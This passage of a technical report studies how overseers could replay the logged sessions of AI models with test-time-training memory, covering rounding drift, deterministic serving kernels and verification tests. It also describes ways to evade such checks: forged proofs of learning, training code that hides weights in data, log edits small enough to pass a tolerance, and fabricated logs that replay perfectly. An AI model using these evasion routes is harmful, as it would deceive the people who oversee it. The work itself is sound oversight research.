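This kind of replay would be useful for oversight. Suppose an assistant with a TTT memory reads a web page halfway through a session and later starts giving strange advice. The overseer could replay the log twice, once unchanged and once with the page replaced by dummy text of the same length, then ask the assistant the same questions with each resulting memory. If it gives the strange advice only with the memory from the unchanged log, the page is a likely cause. A saved copy of the final memory would not allow this comparison.

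Fine-tuning examples are normally separate sequences, but in a session the model reads later tokens while the page is still in its attention window. The overseer would therefore have to block attention to the dummy as well as remove it from the loss.

A deeper problem is that the rest of the log depends on the page. In Unlearning at Scale, the training examples were fixed before the run began, so leaving one out doesn't alter the others. In a session, the model wrote its later replies after reading the page, and some of them may repeat the page's content. Replaying the log without the page would then show the memory as it would be if the page had never changed it but everyone had still said the same things afterwards. To find out what would have happened without the page, the overseer would have to let the model generate new replies from that point on, and would need a user and tools to respond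 to them.

The cost depends almost entirely on where the first missing input lies, because everything after it has to run again. If $m$ missing examples fall at random among $T$ positions, they divide the run into $m + 1$ stretches of roughly equal expected length, and only the stretch before the first can be skipped. With a checkpoint in the ideal place, the expected share of the run to replay is

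$$\frac{(T+1)\,m}{T\,(m+1)} \approx \frac{m}{m+1}$$

Removing one example chosen at random requires replaying half the run on average. Removing 20 requires replaying 95%, and removing 203 requires 99.5%. Checkpoints at fixed intervals can only increase these amounts. Removing the 203 late examples from Pythia 160M required replaying 41% of the run. For the 1,013 random examples in Pythia 2.8B, the replay had to start from the beginning and took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original training. For an overseer, testing one suspicious document near the end of a session takes fairly little compute, but removing everything a particular user ever said would usually require replaying nearly the whole session.

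### Replaying training in order to check it

Researchers used replay to verify training runs before anyone used it for unlearning. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed a way for a model's owner to prove that they trained it. The owner saves checkpoints at intervals, along with the training settings, hashes of the data and a list of which examples went into each step. A verifier picks the intervals in which the weights changed most, repeats them from the saved checkpoints, and accepts the proof if the results are close enough to the owner's.

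They accepted an approximate match because they believed that exactly replaying a whole run was impossible. If the hardware adds a little independent noise at every step, the number of paths the training could take grows exponentially with the number of steps. Their measurements seemed to confirm this. When they retrained a small image classifier for about 78,000 steps with the same starting weights and data order, the copy ended up 0.96 times as far from the original as two independently trained models are from each other. PyTorch's deterministic settings reduced that ratio to 0.57 but did not help with a larger classifier.

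The argument is sound, but it assumes that the noise is present, and a carefully controlled program can remove it. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, mentions a record-and-replay system by Chen and colleagues that exactly reproduced seven deep-learning models, one of them commercial. Abdullah X also achieved exact replay, as did Xia and colleagues.

The tolerance turned out to be a weakness. Other researchers, in papers such as *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), found ways to forge proofs of learning that passed the check. An overseer who accepts an approximate replay of a TTT memory runs a similar risk, because the operator could make any change to the log that shifts the memory by less than the tolerance.

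Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, applied the idea to governments that want to verify each other's large training runs. AI chips would save snapshots of the weights at random moments, and developers would keep a record of the data, settings and checkpoints behind each run. Inspectors would then check that the recorded training produces the snapshots. Shavit rejected having them repeat the whole run because developers would not hand over their data and weights, the rerun would cost as much as the original, hardware noise would make the two runs diverge, and a developer might construct a false record that produced the same snapshot. Shavit therefore proposed repeating only selected segments, on computers that both sides trust.

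The objection that replay takes too many resources is much weaker for a TTT memory, since a session is tiny compared with a training run. Forgery is still a concern. Shavit suggests that developers log a hash of their training data before they start, so that they cannot later invent data to fit a snapshot, but sees no obvious way to do this when a model learns from data that don't exist yet. The tokens in a chat session don't exist in advance either, but the operator could instead send the overseer a hash of each chunk as it fills, which would at least prevent anyone from rewriting the log afterwards.

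Later work on international AI agreements has taken up Shavit's proposal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes the chip snapshots and the partial reruns. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses an attack in which the developer's "training" code overwrites the weights with values hidden in the data. A rerun of that code would match perfectly, so inspectors also have to check what the code does.

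### Agreement between different machines

In all these schemes, the auditor may use a different kind of GPU from the trainer, and the two may round differently. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) addresses this by having both sides compute in 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each layer. This usually removes the discrepancy, but sometimes the two results fall on either side of a rounding boundary and round to different numbers. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded when a result is close enough to a boundary for this to happen, and the auditor copies those decisions.

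This method produced identical weights on three types of NVIDIA GPU, both for an image classifier with 23 million weights and for GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. The auditor needed the trainer's decision only about 20 to 25 times per step, but nobody can yet predict which decisions the auditor will need, so the trainer has to log a huge number that go unused. For GPT-2, the compressed log took up about 20 MB per step. Each step covered 512 tokens, so the log took up roughly 40 KB per token, compared with 4 bytes for the token's ID. A TTT log of that kind would lose most of its size advantage over saved copies of the memory. The extra work also made training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long.

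*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for such a log by using kernels that add numbers in the same order on every GPU. If two companies run the same job and get different results, a referee compares hashes of their checkpoints to find the first step where they differ, then finds the first operation that differs within that step and repeats only that operation. The kernels made a Llama model with a billion weights about 60% slower in both training and inference.

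One of the main limits of *Unlearning at Scale* is that it has no results for more than one GPU. Gensyn, the company most of the *Verde* team came from, has now addressed this. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 48 GPUs for about a month. They fixed the order in which the GPUs combine their gradients, and anyone can now repeat a training step on one ordinary device, even a laptop processor, and get the same bits. The device computes each GPU's share in turn. Repeating all 80,957 steps this way is not feasible, so Gensyn hopes that many volunteers will each check a few.

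Training this way took about five times as long as with a fast version of PyTorch. That is a much larger slowdown than the 60% that Arun and colleagues reported, probably because the comparison is with software tuned for speed. Few companies would accept a fivefold slowdown in a commercial chat service, though an overseer might accept it for occasional replays. However, the overseer can't make this choice alone, because the original session has to run on the same kind of kernels.

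None of these experiments involved a shared server. Each training program set the contents of every batch, so the replay could rebuild the same batches. A chat service processes a user's tokens together with whatever other requests arrive at that moment, and the log of one session doesn't record those requests.

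## In-Place TTT: how rounding differences enter and spread in the memory

A replay can produce a different memory from the original even if the log is complete and the session ran alone on a GPU, because a replay run as prefill may round differently from the original decode. In-Place TTT is a good design for studying the consequences because its memory is a running sum.

### How In-Place TTT writes to its memory

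Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, wanted to give already trained models a memory without adding layers. Each MLP in a Transformer ends by multiplying intermediate values by a matrix. They let that last matrix, called the fast weights, change during use and kept the MLP's other matrices fixed. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen3-4B on another 35 billion tokens, with and without the fast weights. On RULER, a test of long-text reading, the version with fast weights scored 78.7% on texts of 64,000 tokens, and the version without them scored 74.3%.

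The memory changes once per chunk, and chunks of 512 or 1,024 tokens worked best. For chunk $i$, let $Z_i$ hold the intermediate values, with one row per token, and let $\hat V_i$ hold the targets that the memory should associate with them. The model reads from the weights that the previous chunk left and then updates them:

$$W_i = W_{i-1} + \eta\,\hat V_i^{\top} Z_i$$

The targets come from the token embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent tokens at the model's input. Each target mixes the embeddings of nearby tokens, including later ones, so the memory learns what tends to follow a context. A target never uses tokens beyond the end of its own chunk.

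The loss is the negative inner product of the memory's output and the target, so its gradient doesn't depend on $W$. A layer can therefore compute the updates for all chunks at once, form their running totals (a prefix sum) and add each total to the starting weights. Feng and colleagues call this "mathematically equivalent" to updating chunk by chunk, which is true only for numbers with unlimited precision.

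### The same numbers in a different order

If $U_i$ is the update from chunk $i$, then after two chunks the serial form has computed $(W_0 + U_1) + U_2$ and the parallel form has computed $W_0 + (U_1 + U_2)$.

Many models use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, it can represent only even numbers. Suppose a weight starts at 256 and each chunk adds 1. The first sum, 257, is halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual rule for ties rounds it to 256. The serial form therefore gives (256 + 1) + 1 = 256, while the parallel form gives 256 + (1 + 1) = 258. After 100 chunks, the weight is still 256 in the serial form but 356 in the parallel form. In 32-bit arithmetic, which has 24 significant binary digits, the same thing happens at 16,777,216, so the errors are much smaller but still present.

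Additions can change order in other places too. Each entry of $\hat V_i^{\top} Z_i$ is a sum over all the tokens in the chunk, and different kernels may group that sum differently. *Test-Time Training Done Right* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) describes splitting a chunk among several GPUs and adding up their gradients, so even the number of GPUs could affect the last digits. As a rough indication of size, *Expanding Attention* (2026) reports building a different additive memory in two halves and summing them, which in 64-bit arithmetic gave a result that differed from a single pass by 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁴.

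A replay program rewritten from the paper could introduce a much larger error than rounding does. The text of *In-Place Test-Time Training* sums the updates of the chunks before chunk $i$, but its pseudocode uses a cumulative sum, which would normally include chunk $i$. A comment gives the intended meaning, but someone who missed it would build a model in which each chunk reads its own update.

### How an error travels from one update to the next

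Suppose the original run has the memory $W$ and the replay has $W + E$. In the additive rule, both runs then add the same update, apart from a new rounding difference $R_i$, so

$$E_i = E_{i-1} + R_i$$

Old errors stay the same size while new ones accumulate. A session of 128K tokens has 128 chunks of 1,024, and each chunk adds one update to the weights. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding in one addition can shift a weight by about 6 × 10⁻⁸ of its value. The 128 shifts would total about 8 × 10⁻⁶ of the weight if they all went the same way, and about 7 × 10⁻⁷ if their signs were random. In bfloat16, each shift can be as large as 0.4%, so the worst-case total is about half the weight.

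A linear memory like DeltaNet's, with the loss $\tfrac12\lVert Wk - v\rVert^2$, behaves differently, because each update depends on what the memory already holds. Putting $W + E$ into its rule, $W' = W - \eta\,(Wk - v)\,k^{\top}$, and subtracting gives

$$E' = E - \eta\,E k k^{\top} = E\,(I - \eta\,k k^{\top})$$

The update multiplies the part of the error along $k$ by $1 - \eta\lVert k\rVert^2$ and leaves the part at right angles to $k$ unchanged, so the error cannot grow if $\eta\lVert k\rVert^2$ lies between 0 and 2. The one-weight memory, with its step size of 0.5, shows why this condition matters.

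| Key | $\eta k^2$ | Each update multiplies the error by | An error of 0.001 after 10 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.000001 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 4.5 | −3.5 | 276 |

With a key of 3, the memory would be useless even without rounding errors, because its distance from the correct value grows by the same factor. A linear memory that learns stably therefore also prevents rounding errors from growing, but an error at right angles to every later key remains until something else removes it.

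If the memory is a nonlinear network, the matrix $kk^{\top}$ gives way to the Hessian $H$, the table of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the fast weights. With $E$ written as one long vector, a small error follows

$$E' \approx (I - \eta H)\,E$$

In-Place TTT fits this formula with $H = 0$. In general, the error grows in any direction where the loss curves downwards or where its upward curvature exceeds $2/\eta$. For example, suppose a memory with two weights, $f(k) = abk$, is trained repeatedly on the key 1 and the value 1, with half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.5. If $a$ and $b$ are both 0, both gradients are 0 and the memory never learns. If a rounding error has left 0.001 in each weight, the next update multiplies them by about 1.5, and after 20 updates the memory outputs almost exactly 1. No designer would start a memory at that point, but the example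 shows that a tiny error can determine what a nonlinear memory learns, even when the memory learns well.

Decay limits how much rounding errors build up, because a memory that loses a fraction $\alpha$ of its accumulated changes at every update loses the same fraction of its old errors. In the trained models that *ParaTTT* (Loo, Tumma and colleagues, 2026) examined, a typical layer keeps 96% of its accumulated changes per token, which by itself would reduce an error to 1.7% of its size in 100 tokens. The slowest-decaying layer keeps 99.8%, so 82% of the error would remain. If each token adds an error of size $r$ and the Hessian does not amplify existing errors, the total stays below $r/\alpha$, which is $25r$ in the typical layer and $500r$ in the slowest.

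Momentum, by contrast, amplifies errors. An error $e$ in the momentum term $S$ enters the weights at the current update, again as $\beta e$ at the next, then as $\beta^2 e$, and so on. Without decay, these contributions add up to $e/(1-\beta)$, which is ten times the original error when $\beta = 0.9$.

Some designs make errors harder to predict by changing the update. Zhang and colleagues rescale the fast weights to a fixed length after each update to keep repeated gradients from making them explode or fade. This removes errors in their length but not in their direction. They also tried Muon, an optimizer that makes a gradient matrix roughly equally strong in all its main directions. A direction that is almost absent from the gradient, and might be mostly rounding noise, can then have as much influence as the rest. For example, ideal Muon turns a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.001 into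 one with entries 1 and 1, but if rounding had made the small entry −0.001, the result would have entries 1 and −1.

### Errors that reach later updates through activations

So far, both runs have received the same inputs at every update. In a full model, however, changed fast weights also change the activations (the intermediate values the network computes for each token), and later updates depend on those activations.

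In-Place TTT computes the targets $\hat V$ only from tokens and slow weights, so errors in the fast weights don't affect them. But an error in one block's fast weights changes that block's output, which changes $Z$ in the blocks above, and their memories then receive slightly different updates.

In a replay, though, this error can only spread from lower blocks to higher ones. The log fixes the tokens, and the lowest block with fast weights gets its $Z$ from layers that never change, so only rounding disturbs its memory. In TTT-E2E, by contrast, an error in any updated block can affect the updates in all of them, because the gradients start from the model's final prediction.

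Even the upward route could make errors grow faster than the additive rule suggests. Suppose that with each chunk, the lowest memory gains one unit of error and the next memory up gains as much error as the lowest then holds. After 128 chunks, the lower memory has 128 units of error and the upper one has 8,256. The actual rate at which error passes between blocks depends on the trained weights and may be far lower.

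Errors grow as they pass through the layers of an ordinary model. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compared two 16-bit number formats in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights and 22 layers. The gap between their activations grew roughly linearly, from 0.002 at the bottom to 0.92 at the top. TinyLlama has no fast weights, and switching formats is a bigger change than reordering a sum, so the result is better evidence that errors grow across layers than of how large they would become in In-Place TTT.

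### ParaTTT and GradLev

In-Place TTT is easy to parallelize because its gradient doesn't depend on the memory. When the memory is a small nonlinear network, the gradient for each token depends on every earlier update, so the updates can't be parallelized the same way. Two designs from autumn 2026 work around this problem, with very different consequences for replay.

ParaTTT first estimates the gradients for all tokens at once. It then computes the memory those gradients would produce, recomputes the gradients from that memory, and repeats. Loo and colleagues normally use two rounds during prefill. During decode, the model takes the exact gradient step instead. Prefill and decode therefore produce different memory even with perfect arithmetic.

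In theory, each round makes the estimate exact for at least one more token, so closing the gap for a text of $T$ tokens takes at most $T$ rounds. The actual program loses this guarantee because, for stability, it moves only 80% of the way to each new estimate. After two rounds, even the first token's gradient retains 4% of its initial error. Loo and colleagues also prove that the method converges quickly under certain limits on decay and learning rate, but their trained models are far outside those limits.

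To measure the difference, they processed whole documents both ways and counted how often the two versions of a model with 1.3 billion weights ranked the same next token first.

| Rounds in prefill | 4K tokens | 16K tokens | 32K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% |
| 10 | 94.7% | 93.7% | 92.3% |

For comparison, Loo and colleagues ran the same test on Gated DeltaNet, whose parallel and serial forms are mathematically identical. In bfloat16, these agreed on 99.0 to 99.3% of tokens, so rounding alone changed the top choice for about one token in a hundred. ParaTTT's two forms disagreed on more than one in ten. Loo and colleagues warn that the comparison does not show how much of ParaTTT's gap comes from rounding, but most of it probably comes from the method.

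An overseer who replayed a ParaTTT session entirely as prefill would therefore rebuild the wrong memory. So would one who used the exact serial update throughout, because the original prompt was processed with the approximate update. When Loo and colleagues ran 4K documents with the exact update from the first token, the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 5.1% higher than with the two-round prefill it had trained on. Varying the number of rounds during training cut this gap to 1.1%. The log has to record where each prefill began and ended and how many rounds it used, and the replay has to switch methods at the same places.

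GradLev (Liu and Liu, 2026) is easier to replay. Liu and Liu train a second network to predict the gradients for all tokens, which lets the main model train in parallel. They discard this network after training, and in use the model updates after every token. Their theorem states that the parallel and serial forms agree "in exact arithmetic" when the predicted gradients are exact. To test the formula, they supplied the correct gradients to a tiny network for 32 tokens in 64-bit arithmetic, and the results of the two forms differed by less than 10⁻¹⁵. A trained predictor will not be exact, but its errors affect only the slow weights, which are the same in the original run and the replay. As long as the replay also updates token by token, both runs use the serial form, so differences between the parallel and serial forms do not affect the comparison.

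Liu and Liu also explain how a small mismatch at each step can produce a large mismatch overall. In their example, the correct value for each of two tokens is 0, and the rule for the second multiplies any error in the first by $\kappa$. If the first value is off by 0.001 and $\kappa$ is 1,000, the second is off by 1, even though it follows exactly from the first under the rule. An overseer who checks each update separately, starting from the replay's own previous state, could therefore find only tiny discrepancies in a memory that is badly wrong. Liu and Liu present this as a mathematical possibility and do not suggest that their trained model behaves this way.

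### Measurements of drift

Linear memories have been tested more directly. *DeltaLog* (2026) speeds up decoding by postponing writes to the memory, which gives the same result in exact arithmetic. Over 128 tokens, the largest relative error in the memory was 7.9 × 10⁻⁷ for Gated DeltaNet and 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ for KDA, a variant with separate decay rates for different parts of the memory. *KVBuffer* (2026) compares parallel and one-at-a-time decoding on Alibaba's Qwen3-Next for up to 1,024 tokens. The gap between the two stayed stable as the text grew, as the formula for a linear memory predicts when errors shrink about as fast as new ones arrive. In *Systolic Linear Attention* (2026), the output probabilities from a parallel and a step-by-step computation differed by a KL divergence of less than 10⁻⁶ per layer and 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ across a stack of four layers.

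These numbers are small, but rounding in a memory can visibly change what a model does. *Lost in Rounding* (2026) ran six reasoning models with linear memories, once with the memory stored in 32 bits and once in bfloat16. With bfloat16, five of the six reasoned at greater length and hit the length limit more often. The paper also cites an earlier test in which bfloat16 storage lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 87.9% to 72.1%. An overseer who stored the memory in a different format from the original run could easily end up studying a model that behaves differently.

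Stochastic rounding removed the effect in four of the five affected models. It rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average correct. In the earlier example, 256 + 1 would become 256 half the time and 258 the other half, so 100 updates would give 356 on average. But a replay would then also need the random seed.

No published work appears to measure rounding drift in nonlinear fast weights. Feng and colleagues do not report it for In-Place TTT, and ParaTTT's figures combine rounding error with error from its approximation. The nearest result for GradLev comes from running the same evaluations on two types of NVIDIA GPU; the losses differed by up to 0.0001. That is about a twentieth of GradLev's advantage over a method with larger chunks, but it measures differences in the model's predictions, not in its memory.

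A simple experiment would be to run one logged session in serial and parallel form, save the fast weights after every chunk, and plot the distance between the two runs. That distance should be compared with how far the weights have moved from $W_0$, not with the size of the weights. If a session changes the weights by 0.1% and the two runs differ by 0.01%, the error is a tenth of the change, which holds everything the memory has stored.

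Until somebody does this, it is safest to process each part of the log in the same form, serial or parallel, that the original run used. On a shared server, however, the order of additions can also depend on how busy the server is.

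## Language model servers: results that change with load, and what stops it

A language model server runs many people's requests through the GPU together so that one pass over the weights serves all of them. This group of requests, called the batch, changes from step to step as new requests arrive and old ones finish. The same request can produce slightly different numbers in a large batch than in a small one, even though no information passes between users.

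### Why load changes the numbers

Kernels divide their work differently depending on how much there is. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a kernel that adds four numbers for each request. If the batch holds one request, the kernel splits the sum between two of the GPU's processors to keep both busy, which gives (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch holds four requests, each processor can compute whole sums from left to right, which gives ((a + b) + c) + d. The two orders can round to different totals, as with In-Place TTT's running sums.

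A server's results can change with load because its kernels lack batch invariance, the property that a request's result does not depend on which or how many other requests the server processes with it. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from September 2025, showed that the more common explanation, that GPU threads finish in a random order, is mostly wrong for generating text. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave the same bits every time, and in the kernels that a model needs for reading and writing text, the order in which threads finish rarely affects the order of addition. A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would give the same answers, but each user controls only one of those requests.

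To see how much this matters, the lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. It set the temperature to zero, so the model always took the most probable token instead of sampling at random. The model produced 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", and the other 8 said "New York City".

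With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. The lab measured the slowdown on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, using one GPU to generate 1,000 short replies. The normal server took 26 seconds, the first deterministic version took 55, and a later one with a better attention kernel took 42.

A replay cannot diverge into different text as these answers did, because the log fixes every token. But the values the model computes can differ long before any token does, and a TTT memory is built from those values. Two sessions with identical text may therefore leave different memories.

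### Four ways to make a server repeatable

A batch-invariant kernel adds numbers in the same order at every batch size. For attention, this means cutting the stored keys and values into pieces of fixed size. An ordinary kernel might cut 1,000 of them into four pieces of 250 to suit the current load, while the batch-invariant version always makes three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, adopted the lab's kernels but needed another change. Servers cut long prompts into slices so that one user's prompt does not hold up everyone else's. By default, each cut falls where the current slice runs out of room, which depends on the other prompts. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes moving every cut to a multiple of the attention kernel's piece size. In a test of 50 trials with changing batches,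 the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs for the same prompt, while the deterministic mode always produced only one.

Batch-invariant kernels slow down every request in the batch, even if only one customer needs repeatable results. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 11 requests on SGLang, one of which needed determinism, and throughput fell from 931 tokens a second to 415. Their own system reached 911. It generates a few dozen tokens with the fast kernels, then runs them through the model again in a fixed-size window, so that the kernels always add in the same order. If the second pass produces a different token at some position, the system keeps the tokens before it, uses the second pass's token there and discards the rest.

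Even when the tokens match, LLM-42 overwrites the keys and values stored by the fast kernels with those from the second pass, because the stored ones may be wrong in the last digits. A TTT memory would need the same repair.

CoRun, a system by Zhao and colleagues, relies on a weaker property than batch invariance. Most fast kernels give a request the same result at any position in the batch, as long as the batch keeps the same shape. CoRun therefore processes each prompt alone and uses dummy tokens to pad every decode step to a fixed size, which was 256 places in their tests. A decode step for 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels and 32.6 with CoRun. The method suits a full server, because with only one active request, nearly all the work goes into padding and CoRun is slower than the batch-invariant kernels.

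Because of the same property, an operator could keep the fast kernels and log only the shape of the batch at each step. During replay, the overseer could fill the other places in the batch with dummy requests, so the log would not need to contain any other user's text. But attention kernels may also split their work according to the lengths of the other requests, so the log would need those lengths too. The method could also fail for models that send each token to a few of many subnetworks, because a full subnetwork may not accept more tokens. Replaying one session would also take about as much computation as running the whole original batch.

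In the test that matters most for replay, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, had a server generate a reply one token at a time. They then gave the prompt and reply to a fresh server as existing text and compared the logits, the scores from which a model picks its next token. With Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the batch-invariant mode of vLLM, another widely used serving program, matched in all 384 comparisons. SGLang's deterministic mode also matched in all 384 with one attention kernel, but in only 3 with another. With Google's Gemma 3 4B, none of the four deterministic configurations passed. The best matched in 192 comparisons and the others in 5 or fewer.

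Vosti, their own server, passed this test and every other one they ran, a total of 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It chooses its kernels at startup and doesn't change them with load. It reuses stored keys and values only after checking that the same earlier tokens produced them. One computer-checked proof covers the scheduling and storage, and a separate program proves that each kernel performs the same operations on a given token in the same order. Both proofs assume that the compiler and the GPU work correctly. Because they show only that the outputs repeat, a server that always returned zeros would also pass.

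| System | What stays the same | Tested on | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang's deterministic mode | Outputs at any load, at first only for dense models on one or two GPUs | H100 and H200 | 34% more time on average |
| LLM-42 | Tokens of the requests that ask for it | H100 | Up to 11% of tokens recomputed offline if every request asks |
| CoRun | Tokens, for one fixed set of hardware and software | GPU type not given | 15 to 324% more throughput than vLLM's batch-invariant mode, usually less than the normal mode |
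| Vosti | Logits, bit for bit, in prefill and decode | One H200 | Decodes 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but slower than SGLang's deterministic mode |

The measured overhead of determinism varies between studies. Gond and colleagues found LLM-42 faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight workloads, even when every request required determinism. Zhao and colleagues found it slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode under that condition, and it discarded between 18 and 45% of its fast tokens, depending on the model. CoRun's determinism is supported by a proof by induction much like the one for TTT-E2E, but its test used only 32 prompts per model and generated at most eight tokens for each.

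Vosti's guarantee is the most useful to an overseer, who can then replay a whole session as prefill. CoRun and LLM-42 treat prompts and generated tokens differently, so a replay would have to distinguish them in the same places as the original session did.

### Gradients and weight updates

All four guarantees cover only the model's outputs, not gradients or weight changes, because an ordinary server computes neither. LMSYS made a complete reinforcement-learning job repeatable, but this required separate settings in the training program, including an older attention kernel. A training program can also control what goes into its own batches.

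How much is missing depends on the TTT design. In-Place TTT and DeltaNet need no backward pass, which carries the gradient from the loss back through the network. Their updates are matrix products, which a kernel with a fixed order of addition could handle. Qin and colleagues say that for Vosti to support Gated DeltaNet, the server would have to tie each stored memory to the exact tokens behind it, and the parallel and serial forms of the update would have to agree bit for bit.

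TTT-E2E also needs a deterministic backward pass through attention, because its gradient starts at the final prediction and passes back through attention layers to reach the fast weights. Finishing order does affect the result here, since fast backward kernels let many groups of threads add to the same gradient as each group finishes. Two runs can therefore differ even on an otherwise idle GPU. *DASH* (2026) measured differences of about 10⁻⁴ between identical backward passes. A kernel can avoid these differences by making the groups wait to add in a fixed order, but this reduces throughput by up to 38% in FlashAttention-3, a widely used set of attention kernels.

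The kernel in *FoldAttention* (Achanta, 2026) avoids the waiting by picking a step size before it adds anything and rounding every contribution to a whole number of steps. Whole numbers give the same total in any order. With a step of 0.1, for example, the contributions 0.26, 0.31 and 0.42 become 3, 3 and 4, which always total 10 steps, or 1.0. The exact sum is 0.99, but the real steps are far finer than in this example. Each request's step size depends only on its own numbers, and on an H100 a request's gradients had the same bits whether it ran alone or packed with others. The kernel was about 5% faster than the fastest one without this guarantee.

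Attention is only one part of the backward pass, and no published server appears to implement the rest. The gradient for a weight matrix is a sum over all the tokens in a chunk, so the kernel has to add the terms in a fixed order. Each session has its own fast weights, so the server cannot merge sums from different sessions, but it would probably run many updates in one kernel to save time. The way that kernel splits each sum must not depend on how many sessions are updating at that moment. Gradient clipping needs the length of the whole gradient, which in the 760-million-weight version of TTT-E2E is computed from a sum of 88 million squares, and the order of that sum matters too.

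The scheduler also has to apply each memory update after the same token, whatever the load. Where it splits long prompts, the splits would have to line up with the chunk boundaries, as SGLang's splits already do with the attention pieces. In a system like LLM-42, the update would have to wait for the second pass, because a token the system later discards must never reach the memory.

An operator would then have to repeat the tests whenever a kernel changed. In *God Does Not Play Dice*, Bao, Wang and Chen (2026) examined 83 published kernels written by AI agents and found that 19 were not batch-invariant. Ordinary correctness tests allow small numerical errors, so a kernel with this fault can still pass them.

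### Comparing runs that do not match exactly

If the operator and the overseer cannot run the same kernels, the overseer has to decide how much disagreement to accept. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this for generated tokens. Many servers pick a token by adding a random number, generated from a seed, to each candidate's logit and taking the highest total. A checker with the seed and the model can run the finished text through the model once, add the same random numbers and see whether the same token has the highest total.

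The logged token had the highest total in over 98% of cases. When another token has a higher total, the checker records the gap between the two. A gap of 0.02 looks like rounding, while a gap of 3 suggests a different model or seed. The checker caps very large gaps, averages over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold set from runs on trusted machines.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models, with 2,000 prompts and replies of up to 512 tokens. The table gives the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three, with honest runs from two types of GPU. Each figure is the chance that a group of tokens from the altered server scores higher than a group from an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

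| Change to the server | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.9999 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 0.978 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Keys and values stored in 8 bits | 0.832 | 0.979 | 1.0000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.528 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

The test barely detected the change in temperature. When the checker used the same type of GPU and the same software as the server, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even this change.

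An overseer could apply this test unchanged to a TTT model by rebuilding the memory from the log and checking whether the model with that memory picks the logged tokens. The test would reveal an error in the memory only to the extent that the error changed the replies. If the conversation never came back to a stored fact, the model would produce almost the same tokens even if that fact were altered in the memory.

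Comparing the memories themselves should be more sensitive. The same paper has a second method, for activations, in which the server and the checker multiply them by the same random matrix. This reduces thousands of numbers to a few while roughly preserving the distances between them. It recognized 4-bit weights almost perfectly from two tokens. For fast weights, let $P$ be a random matrix that produces 32 numbers, $W_i$ the original memory after chunk $i$, and $W'_i$ the replayed one. The overseer could compute

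$$d_i = \frac{\lVert P(W_i - W'_i)\rVert}{\lVert P(W'_i - W_0)\rVert}$$

which estimates the disagreement as a share of everything the session has written. The server would send $P(W_i - W_0)$, or 128 bytes per chunk, where a full copy of the memory takes 352 MB. A length estimated from 32 numbers is typically within about an eighth of the true one.

The operator would set a threshold by processing the same logged sessions many times at different loads and measuring how large $d_i$ gets. A separate alarm for every chunk would go off too often. If 1% of honest chunks exceeded the threshold, independently of each other, 72% of honest sessions with 128 chunks would raise at least one alarm. The threshold should therefore apply to the session as a whole, for example to its largest $d_i$.

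### What a tolerance lets through

As with proof-of-learning, an edit to the log will pass if it moves the memory by less than the tolerance. In the one-weight memory with a step size of 0.5 and keys of 1, changing a stored value by 1 shifts the weight by 0.5. Each later update halves the shift, so after six more updates it is 0.0078. With a tolerance of 0.01, an overseer who compared only the final memories would miss the change, so the overseer has to compare them at every chunk.

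Small edits might pass even then. Suppose the tolerance is a tenth of one chunk's update, and the gradients of the chunk's 1,024 tokens have equal lengths and unrelated directions. Replacing $m$ tokens would then move the update by about $\sqrt{2m/1024}$ of its length, so an edit that replaced five tokens would pass. That is enough to change "not" to "also" or to alter a sum of money. Real edits probably move the update further, because each token also affects the gradients of the tokens around it. In Dong and Qin's experiment, splitting one token in 25 moved the update nearly three times as far as the formula gives.

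Accepting more kinds of hardware and software makes the problem worse, since the tolerance has to cover the noisiest of them. Karvonen and colleagues left one honest program out of their main baseline for Qwen3-30B-A3B because its normal noise was about as large as the effect of storing keys and values in 8 bits, a change the test was supposed to catch.

### Whether the log is the true one

Rounding may stop an honest operator's replay from matching, yet a dishonest operator's log of a session that never took place can replay perfectly. Karvonen and colleagues make a similar point about comparing activations. A provider could write any text, run the model over it and send activations that match. The comparison would prove that the model can process the text, but not that the model wrote it.

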